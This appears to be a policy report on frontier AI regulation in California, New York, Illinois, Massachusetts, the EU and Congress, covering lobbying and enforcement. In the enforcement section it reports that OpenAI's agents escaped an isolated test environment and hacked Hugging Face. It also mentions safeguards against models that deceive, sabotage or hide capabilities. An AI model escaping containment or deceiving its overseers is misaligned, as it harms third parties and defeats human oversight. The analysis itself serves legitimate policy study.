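| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from a state department |
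| Theft of a model's weights | Report it if it could lead to safety risks | Report it only if someone is hurt or killed |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees responsible for safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 | 50 |

The last change made the bill stricter, and the others weakened it. Legislators also cut the maximum fine to a tenth of the original.

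The change to the rules on stolen weights may matter most in an emergency. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. Under the final law, a developer can wait until somebody is injured before reporting the theft to the state, and by then the thief may have been using the model for months.

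It isn't clear who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesperson said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener also talked to TechNet, a trade association. When the Public Press asked who had made the individual edits, his staff said they couldn't answer. So we can't say that Anthropic negotiated the removal of the audits, or that safety groups agreed to it.

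The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the changes but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. The trade associations wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

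Anthropic changed its position and endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the second round of amendments. In its letter of support, it contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also said the law would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and that without such a law, they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

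In the threat model's terms, D was very low for Anthropic because it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. The law would mainly stop its rivals from doing less. This is sincere support in Vormedal and Meckling's sense, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a rule that forced it to change what it does.

More than 50 organisations supported the bill, including trade unions and groups that work on children's safety. Some of these supporters had reservations. For example, Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, criticised the rule on stolen weights. According to The Public Press, five companies are large enough for the law to cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Of these, only Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

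Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, although his objection to SB 1047 applied at least as well to it. SB 53 covered only developers of very large models and put most of its duties on those with high revenue, and his own working group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The bill's lighter duties probably mattered more to him, as did its following a report he had commissioned. Opposition had also shrunk, with the committee listing nine organisations that opposed SB 53 outright or unless amended, compared with 165 against SB 1047. The committee warns, though, that some may not have had time to update their positions after the late changes.

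Anthropic gave at least some support to both bills, but only SB 53 became law. Its endorsement may have helped, but the outcomes are equally consistent with a governor signing mild bills and vetoing strict ones, regardless of which developer supports them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, before California finished work on SB 53. The version it passed would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless people are in imminent danger. The theft of a model would have counted as an incident if it clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. State officials could also have read most of what a company redacted from its safety plan.

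Anthropic gave feedback on New York's bill and complained that some of its definitions were too broad or unclear. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law, and signed it in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, but by then the governor had settled the text, and much of it resembled the California law they already had to follow.

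In Illinois, OpenAI backed SB 3444, a liability shield for AI developers. Anthropic opposed the bill, even though it would presumably have protected Anthropic too.

Illinois also adopted SB 315, which requires an annual independent audit of whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. California had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 the year before.

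CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state AI proposals have so far made little progress, while more modest ones that match existing industry practice have become law. The California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### California's rules for auditors

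States that want audits need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones, and two California bills dealt with this. SB 813 began in 2025 as something close to Ball's plan for private regulators, in which certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have set up a register of AI auditors.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, which doesn't give the bill's number. At about the time the governor's office announced the signature, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company would support it.

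An endorsement that late can't have done much to get the law passed. OpenAI might have helped in private beforehand, but it gave up nothing by endorsing the law publicly, so the endorsement is weak evidence that it wants strict auditors. The endorsement does make it slightly more awkward for OpenAI to attack the law later.

### The Massachusetts split

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate began debating an economic development bill that includes some AI safety rules. Large developers would have to set safety frameworks. The only provision on outside audits that the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* describes is a commission that would consider whether to require them.

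The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) contains the much more ambitious amendment that followed. The amendment would require large developers to publish a report on their models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days, hire outside evaluators to assess those risks independently at least every 120 days, and commission a compliance audit every year.

Auditors and evaluators check different things. If a developer's framework promises one week of tests for dangerous cyber capabilities before each launch, an auditor can confirm that the tests took place and lasted a week, but an evaluator can say that a week was too short, or that the model is dangerous despite passing. Under the amendment, the evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and would have to say publicly whether they disagreed with anything in its risk report.

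The wording seems to require more than the evaluation every four months that press accounts describe. An evaluator has to start within 30 days of each risk report. If reports come out on day 0 and day 180, the first evaluation starts by day 30 and the next can't start before day 180. That gap of at least 150 days is longer than the 120 allowed, so the developer needs another evaluation in between. A developer that published the minimum two reports a year would need about four evaluations, while one that published three reports could manage with three.

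Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, safety groups also support the AI provisions, while OpenAI and Google oppose them.

OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He said the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worry legislators. The amendment doesn't make developers wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan reports that the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development. Any delay would have to come from the time evaluators take up, or from a developer's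 reluctance to launch a model just before a critical report.

Google objects that there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of testing, so companies can't know whether they are complying (Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*). The amendment's timetable partly supports this objection. Evaluations could start in January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to publish standards for evaluators. The first few rounds might therefore depend heavily on which evaluators the developers picked.

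Developers would also pay the evaluators, unless the state found other money. The amendment forbids tying payment to results and bars evaluators from depending financially on the developer. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract in four months still has a reason to be lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did. The amendment tries to counter this by making the reports public and letting the attorney general rate evaluators on their rigour and record of finding problems.

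The evaluations aren't law yet. The Senate passed them on 23 July as part of a package with $575.4 million of borrowing for things like housing, research and AI development, according to Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026), so a senator could have voted for it without caring much about frontier models. Governor Maura Healey, who is trying to attract AI companies to the state, didn't include the safeguards in her original proposal, and the House has to agree to them too. A committee of both chambers took up the bill in September, and its outcome depends on their negotiations, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. ‘Future Booth’ gives residents a direct line to lawmakers*.

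The public seems to support state AI rules in general. MassINC (2026) found that 75% of voters supported a package of them and 13% opposed it. The document's title includes Anthropic's name, so the company may have been involved in the poll. The summary describes the package as risk mitigation, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and enforcement. It doesn't mention frequent outside evaluations, the part that developers are fighting over, so the poll isn't good evidence of support for them.

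### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

OpenAI has formed one open alliance with a public-interest group, on a different subject. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and technology, had proposed a California ballot measure on AI and child safety, and OpenAI had proposed its own. In January 2026 they replaced the two measures with a joint initiative.

The threat of competing ballot measures explains the joint text quite well. If OpenAI thought voters might approve Common Sense Media's version, agreeing to a joint text was a way to avoid a measure it liked less. Common Sense Media no longer had to fight a rich opponent with a competing measure. A ballot measure is also an unusually credible threat, because campaigners can take it to voters without first persuading a legislature.

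On 10 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which sets protections for children who use companion chatbots and requires the chatbots' operators to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. He signed two other laws on children's online safety the same day. We can't tell how much the alliance contributed to SB 1119, because child safety was already popular with legislators and they might have passed something similar without its help.

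Common Sense Media's alliance with OpenAI didn't extend to frontier AI. The group supported SB 53 in 2025 while OpenAI was asking for a way around parts of it, and in September 2026 it signed the letter to Senate leaders that no developer signed. Working with a developer on one bill evidently didn't stop it from pressing for stricter rules elsewhere. Publicly accusing OpenAI of breaking the rules they had proposed together would be a harder test of its independence.

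### Whether support followed weaker duties

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, tried to soften the state's SB 53, welcomed New York's RAISE Act after Governor Hochul changed it, and opposed the evaluations in Massachusetts' bill.

OpenAI praised SB 315 in August 2026, when it wrote to Massachusetts legislators who were considering much stricter rules. The praise looks like an exception because SB 315's yearly audits go further than SB 53, but OpenAI was urging the legislators to copy Illinois instead. It later said that the federal government should handle independent assessments. OpenAI already has to comply in Illinois, so a matching law would add little to its costs. If an audit cost $5 million and one report satisfied both states, the second law would add almost nothing, while four evaluations a year at the same price would cost $20 million.

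OpenAI's argument may still be right. If every state wrote its own testing rules, developers could spend a lot of money repeating similar work, with little benefit to anyone. But OpenAI's support for Illinois' audits is weak evidence that it would have wanted them without the threat of something stricter.

Anthropic's positions are harder to explain this way. It became more supportive when California's duties got lighter in 2025, but a year later it backed the strictest of these proposals. Its view of the risks may have changed in the meantime, or it may have wanted audits all along and accepted SB 53 without them because that was the bill available. Its objection to the RAISE Act's definitions suggests that it cares about how clearly duties are written as well as how demanding they are.

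Even when a developer supported a bill after its duties were weakened, the sponsors may not have weakened it to win that support. Sponsors also weaken bills when they expect to lose, and a governor's objections can matter more than any company's. Nobody has said publicly who wanted the audits removed from SB 53.

### Whether any developer backed a rule costly to itself

The best candidate is Anthropic in Massachusetts. It would have to give outside evaluators regular access to its most capable models, including ones its competitors hadn't seen, and let them publish their disagreements with the company. The fees would be small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but Anthropic could lose customers if an evaluator found that a model was more dangerous than it had claimed.

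Less flattering explanations are possible. If Anthropic already does much of this work, the rule would burden its rivals OpenAI and Google more. Anthropic might also gain a reputation for caution even if the evaluations never become law. And according to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so the company may not expect the Massachusetts version to apply for long.

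Suppose the evaluations cost Anthropic $30 million a year, including staff time and lost sales, and cost OpenAI and Google $40 million each. Raising its rivals' costs would help Anthropic only if it won customers from them. At a 20% profit margin, it would need $150 million in extra sales a year to break even. That could happen if evaluations delayed its rivals' launches by weeks, but it seems unlikely if they only added expense. Nobody has published good estimates of either effect.

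Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is also some evidence that it will turn down a benefit, since it could have stayed silent and taken the bill's liability protection. It may have expected to gain less than OpenAI, though, because a liability shield is worth more to a developer that expects to be sued.

None of these bills provides a comparable example involving OpenAI, Google or Meta. This comparison covers only their public positions, and a company can do more to help or hurt a bill in a private meeting than in a letter.

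### The same partners, and very few bills

Safety groups have repeatedly taken the same side as Anthropic on state AI bills. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and Anthropic cautiously supported one and endorsed the other. In Massachusetts, Anthropic is again siding with safety groups and against OpenAI. Anthropic and the groups mostly seem to have backed the same bills separately, though Anthropic's technical help with SB 53 brought it fairly close to an open alliance.

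If safety groups can usually count on only one developer, they have less bargaining power over it than if they could choose among three. Their joint support might also give a regulator less political protection, because a government hostile to Anthropic could dismiss the whole coalition.

These bills are too few to support many further conclusions. They come from four states, and they aren't independent. SB 53 was a response to the failure of SB 1047, Hochul had California's law to refer to when she revised the RAISE Act, and the Massachusetts Senate went beyond what Illinois had just done. One governor, Newsom, decided whether to sign each of Wiener's two bills. The sample also leaves out bills that died early because no developer or safety group took an interest.

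Only two bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, had support from both a developer and safety groups before a governor decided on them. SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed. Assuming a bill has a 50% chance of becoming law if joint support makes no difference and an 80% chance if it helps, the chance that exactly one of two bills passes is 50% in the first case and 32% in the second. Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely should now put the chance that joint support helps at 39%. If Massachusetts enacts its bill on evaluations, that figure will rise to 51%.

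## How AI safety laws have been enforced so far

SB 53, which Anthropic and safety groups supported, has applied in California since January 2026. No fine under it is publicly known, but the attorney general's office won't confirm or deny investigations, so one may be under way. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents hacked another company. According to press accounts, the case relies on general laws that apply to every business.

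### Who can punish a developer

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
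| Fines possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

SB 53 created no new enforcement agency. Attorney General Rob Bonta enforces it from an office that also handles gun violence, health care and environmental cases, and it isn't publicly clear how many of its lawyers work on frontier AI. New York's new office will be able to charge large developers for its running costs, so its budget should be harder to cut than one that depends on a yearly vote by legislators, a dependence Stigler identified as a weakness.

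The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count, but some of them promote AI instead of supervising it. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, so the office's staff have more to supervise.

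Developers have had duties under the EU rules since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. By December, its enforcement record could cover four months at most. Officials can also ask a company for information without announcing it, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that they weren't enforcing the rules.

Safety groups have few formal powers under any of these laws. In California, anyone can report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. But only the attorney general can seek a fine. In Europe, businesses that build on a model can file a formal complaint about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. A group like Encode would have to persuade one of those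 businesses or the panel to act, or write to the Commission informally.

The laws also differ in how regulators would find out about a violation. California requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside assessors, and CSIS reports that New York settled on the same rule after fierce opposition to mandatory evaluation. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028. Until then, state officials depend mostly on what developers publish and on people who read it closely.

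### What the maximum fines would deter

For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, the largest EU fine is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.002% of the same turnover. The developer earns that much in about ten minutes, compared with 11 days for the EU fine.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises the $20 million of yearly safety tests from the earlier example. The EU's maximum fine would make the tests worth running if the developer saw even a 1.3% chance of having to pay it. A single California fine wouldn't be enough to deter the developer from skipping them, even if punishment were certain. At a 20% chance of punishment, California would need to charge 100 separate violations.

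This comparison is a little unfair to SB 53. Complying costs almost nothing for a developer that would have followed its own framework anyway, so a small fine is enough. But if following the framework would delay a launch by two weeks and cost $100 million, a $1 million fine alone won't change the decision. The developer might still comply to avoid bad publicity or to keep the violation from being used against it in another lawsuit.

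The EU's maximum fine may also deter less than it seems to. Fining an American company $1.5 billion could provoke the US government, so the Commission may be reluctant to do it. Routine, moderate fines can deter more than a small chance of an enormous one. If a developer sees a 2% chance of a $1.5 billion fine for some violation, the expected punishment is $30 million. If the Commission were known to impose fines of $150 million for such violations, and the developer saw a 30% chance of one, the expected punishment would be $45 million.

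Besides fining this developer, the Commission could order it off the European market. If a quarter of the developer's turnover came from Europe, a one-month ban would cost it about $1 billion in sales.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, the one-person watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety procedures.

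Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research, hiding what they can do or behaving in similar ways. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Under SB 53, failing to follow the framework would have been illegal.

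OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

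The watchdog seems to be right about timing. If a company can wait until it releases a model to say what its promise meant, it can always choose a meaning that it has satisfied. But a court would still have to interpret the framework to decide whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because a model that can't act for long without supervision has fewer chances to sabotage anything.

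The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but declined to say whether it was investigating. No finding on the complaint has become public. One person with no right to sue detected a possible violation within days and got the company to defend itself in the press, but couldn't get an answer from the state.

The dispute also shows a weakness in laws that make companies follow their own rules, because each developer chooses how vague its rules are. In the first compliance example, the agency won 80% of its cases. If vague frameworks cut that to 40%, the chance of punishment would fall from 20% to 10%. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

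An annual audit like the one Illinois plans would help somewhat, since an auditor would have to decide what the framework meant. It would help more if governments approved such rules before enforcing them, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, because officials could ask OpenAI to clarify the sentence first.

### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and then subpoenaed information about OpenAI's other cybersecurity incidents too, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena went out at the end of September, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November.

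Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safety practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of "80 known incidents". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

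OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

The two sides disagree most directly about information. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and says it still doesn't know how many incidents there were. This is only the state's account, and seven weeks isn't long for a large company to produce documents, but the complaint fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about relying on developers for information. A regulator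 with the power to demand documents may still have to go to court to get them.

### Why not SB 53?

The reported grounds for the suit are public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. That law also covers unlawful practices, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, though the press accounts don't mention one.

One reason the state might prefer the general laws is that SB 53 is narrow. Nolan notes that the catastrophic risks it covers are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if it kills or injures somebody. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen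 in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could contest each part of that definition.

SB 53 is also a more obvious target for the federal task force that challenges state AI laws. It would be harder to argue that California can't apply its ordinary rules on business conduct to an AI company.

*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations.

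| What counts as one violation | Number | Total at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each known incident | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each misled user (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

At 400 violations, the total equals the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and at 600,000 it equals the $1.5 billion EU fine. A developer can't easily predict which count a court will choose. Penalties this uncertain may still deter, but a developer can't tell from them which precautions would be enough to avoid a penalty, much as foreign crews couldn't tell whether they were within the American dolphin limit.

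A court order might matter more than the money. If a judge required OpenAI to test its models in a properly isolated environment with outside checks, the company would have duties that SB 53 doesn't impose.

Bonta had earlier used a separate power over OpenAI, which came from his office's supervision of the company's charitable assets. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, he negotiated concessions meant to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He couldn't use this power on a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

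The suit is also some evidence that a state will act against a company it depends on. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Callander's race suggests that such an important industry would be hard to regulate. Perhaps it is, and the state sued only because the attack was so public.

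### Other plaintiffs

Other states also rely on general law. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, the Associated Press reports. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Uthmeier is a Republican and California's attorney general is a Democrat, so developers can't assume that officials from either party will leave them alone.

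Days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits also reportedly filed a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a pause in AI development. The source, Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, is a Russian trade-press article that relies on the American outlet MediaPost, so the details need some caution.

If the report is right, the non-profits are suing Anthropic, the developer that has most often sided with safety groups, along with developers that haven't. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and for the Massachusetts evaluations didn't protect it. That could make developers wonder what they gain from supporting a law, though Public Citizen never promised them anything.

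These cases are also evidence about whether rival developers would defend a regulator that punishes one of them. OpenAI's main public defence is that every major lab has the same problem. Bonta's office referred to serious incidents at several of them in its September statement. A developer that has had its own incidents has good reason to keep quiet about the suit, because a state could use the same legal theory against it.

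### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most capable models.

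When the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires.

The Act applies whether or not a developer signs the code, so Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI and faces the same maximum fine. But the Commission said it would supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the code, and that it might reduce a fine in view of their commitments. During the first year, it would treat a signatory that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A developer that refused to sign would have to explain how it complied by other means and could expect more requests for information.

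Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with $50 billion in turnover has broken the Act. It faces a 10% chance of the full $1.5 billion fine if it hasn't signed, and a 5% chance of a $1 billion fine if it has.

| | Chance of a fine | Fine | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to sign | 10% | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| Signed | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million |

The developer should sign if following the code would add less than $100 million to what it would spend complying in its own way. Signing would then be what Vormedal and Meckling call strategic support.

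In this example signing also weakens deterrence, because a signatory that breaks the rules expects a third of the punishment that a developer that refused to sign would. In practice, signing could also make officials more likely to notice a violation, because signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and detailed reports on their riskiest models. If that raised a signatory's chance of a fine from 5% to 15%, its expected punishment would be $150 million, the same as for a developer that refused.

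Nobody outside the Commission can yet tell which effect is larger. The power to fine began only when the good-faith year ended in August 2026, so neither group could be fined before then. The number of information requests each developer has received, and how long it took to answer them, would be useful evidence. Even with those figures, the comparison would be difficult because Meta is the only large American developer that rejected the whole code. Officials might also treat Meta differently because it has released many of its models for anyone to download.

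### Joint support and the record so far

SB 53 is the only one of these laws that had joint support before a governor signed it and has been in force long enough to produce a case. Anthropic was the only large developer among those supporters, and the best-known complaint was about another large developer, OpenAI.

The lack of a known fine says almost nothing about whether joint support helps. Suppose a jointly supported law has a 10% chance of producing a public fine in its first year, while the same law without joint support has a 5% chance. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that joint support makes this difference or makes none should, after a year without a fine, put the chance that it does at

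0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49%

A fine would have been more informative and would have raised the figure to 67%.

The strongest action so far, California's suit, apparently relies on laws that no alliance of developers and safety groups campaigned for. This is evidence that an attorney general can be willing to take on a frontier developer without such an alliance. Joint support could still be useful, because the suit followed an unusually public failure, and joint support is supposed to help most with violations that don't make the news, like the one in The Midas Project's complaint. If California and New York's office both investigate similar complaints over the next few years, it may become possible to compare how often each state acts on a credible one. But the two states' laws are very similar and both had some support from developers, so testing whether that support affects enforcement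 would also require a law that developers had opposed to the end.

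## How developers and safety groups split over a federal law in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that covered everything from teacher training to safety rules for the largest models. It would also have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI models. This freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that states could have kept their rules on how people use AI, as well as general laws such as consumer protection.

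The freeze drew most of the opposition. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A subheading in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze to have state laws struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

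In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the think tank Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws made it worse than nothing. He and the sponsors seem to have agreed on much of what developers should have to do, but disagreed about whether states should keep the power to require more.

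### What the FRONTIER Act changed

The sponsors then broke up the package and put the safety rules for frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December on a combined bill.

The Act replaced the general freeze with a narrower one that still let states protect children. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Those are the main subjects of the state laws safety groups had fought for.

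Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed evaluators, welcomed the bill but asked for one major improvement. It wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill's text supports this criticism. Under the U.S. House version, the biggest developers can face fines for refusing an evaluator access or ignoring its report. But if the evaluator finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer only has to describe, within 14 days, what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The Under Secretary could write rules requiring corrections. Without such rules, the government would have few options between a fine for missing paperwork and an emergency order to stop the model.

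### The Senate bill and the White House accord

Senate majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. It appears to be the bill Reuters described in mid-September, which would have let the commerce secretary send auditors to developers. Congress left for the election campaign without passing it or any other AI law.

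On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who has encouraged what he calls self-policing. The accord calls for companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves open the possibility of later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

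Meta and Anthropic have disagreed sharply about binding rules, yet both signed the accord, which suggests that it required little of either company.

The accord might still affect a law's prospects. In the threat model, if a stricter law would reduce a developer's payoff by 100 units and the accord cuts the law's chance of passing from 40% to 30%, signing raises the developer's expected payoff by 10 units. Legislators who oppose regulation can point to the accord as a reason to wait. But if a company publicly breaks its promise, the accord could become an argument for legislation.

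### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. It called for evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, third-party audits, and a condition developers would apparently have to meet to sell to the government.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) published a marked-up critique of it. Its first complaint is that these requirements depend on methods and documents that nobody has produced yet, so the list of duties omits the steps that have to come first.

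OpenAI can sincerely favour federal audits and still benefit from a law that delays them until the government agrees on a method. If an audit costs $20 million a year and agreement takes three years, the delay saves a developer $60 million.

OpenAI's opposition to the Massachusetts evaluations fits this explanation, but it also fits a more sympathetic one, since the public might learn very little from an evaluation without an agreed method. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by accepting a deadline for the government to publish its methods, with evaluators free to use their own methods if the government misses it.

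Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and he thought Congress could move quickly on these. A month later, one of those developers produced a draft law on the same subjects, and the safety groups strongly opposed it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill and reported that Anthropic had been showing it to members of Congress. Anthropic said the draft was its June framework written as a bill.

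Much of the criticism compared it with the FRONTIER Act. The table gives the differences that matter most for enforcement.

| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Harm the model must threaten | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
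| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the government |
| Detailed federal rules | Within 180 days | Almost none, according to Bullock |
| State laws it overrides | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The blogger thezvi collected the first reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had written with Ball about regulating frontier developers, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Bullock thought it was "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, and he preferred its provisions on auditors' access to information. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, at a time when politics had moved towards stricter rules.

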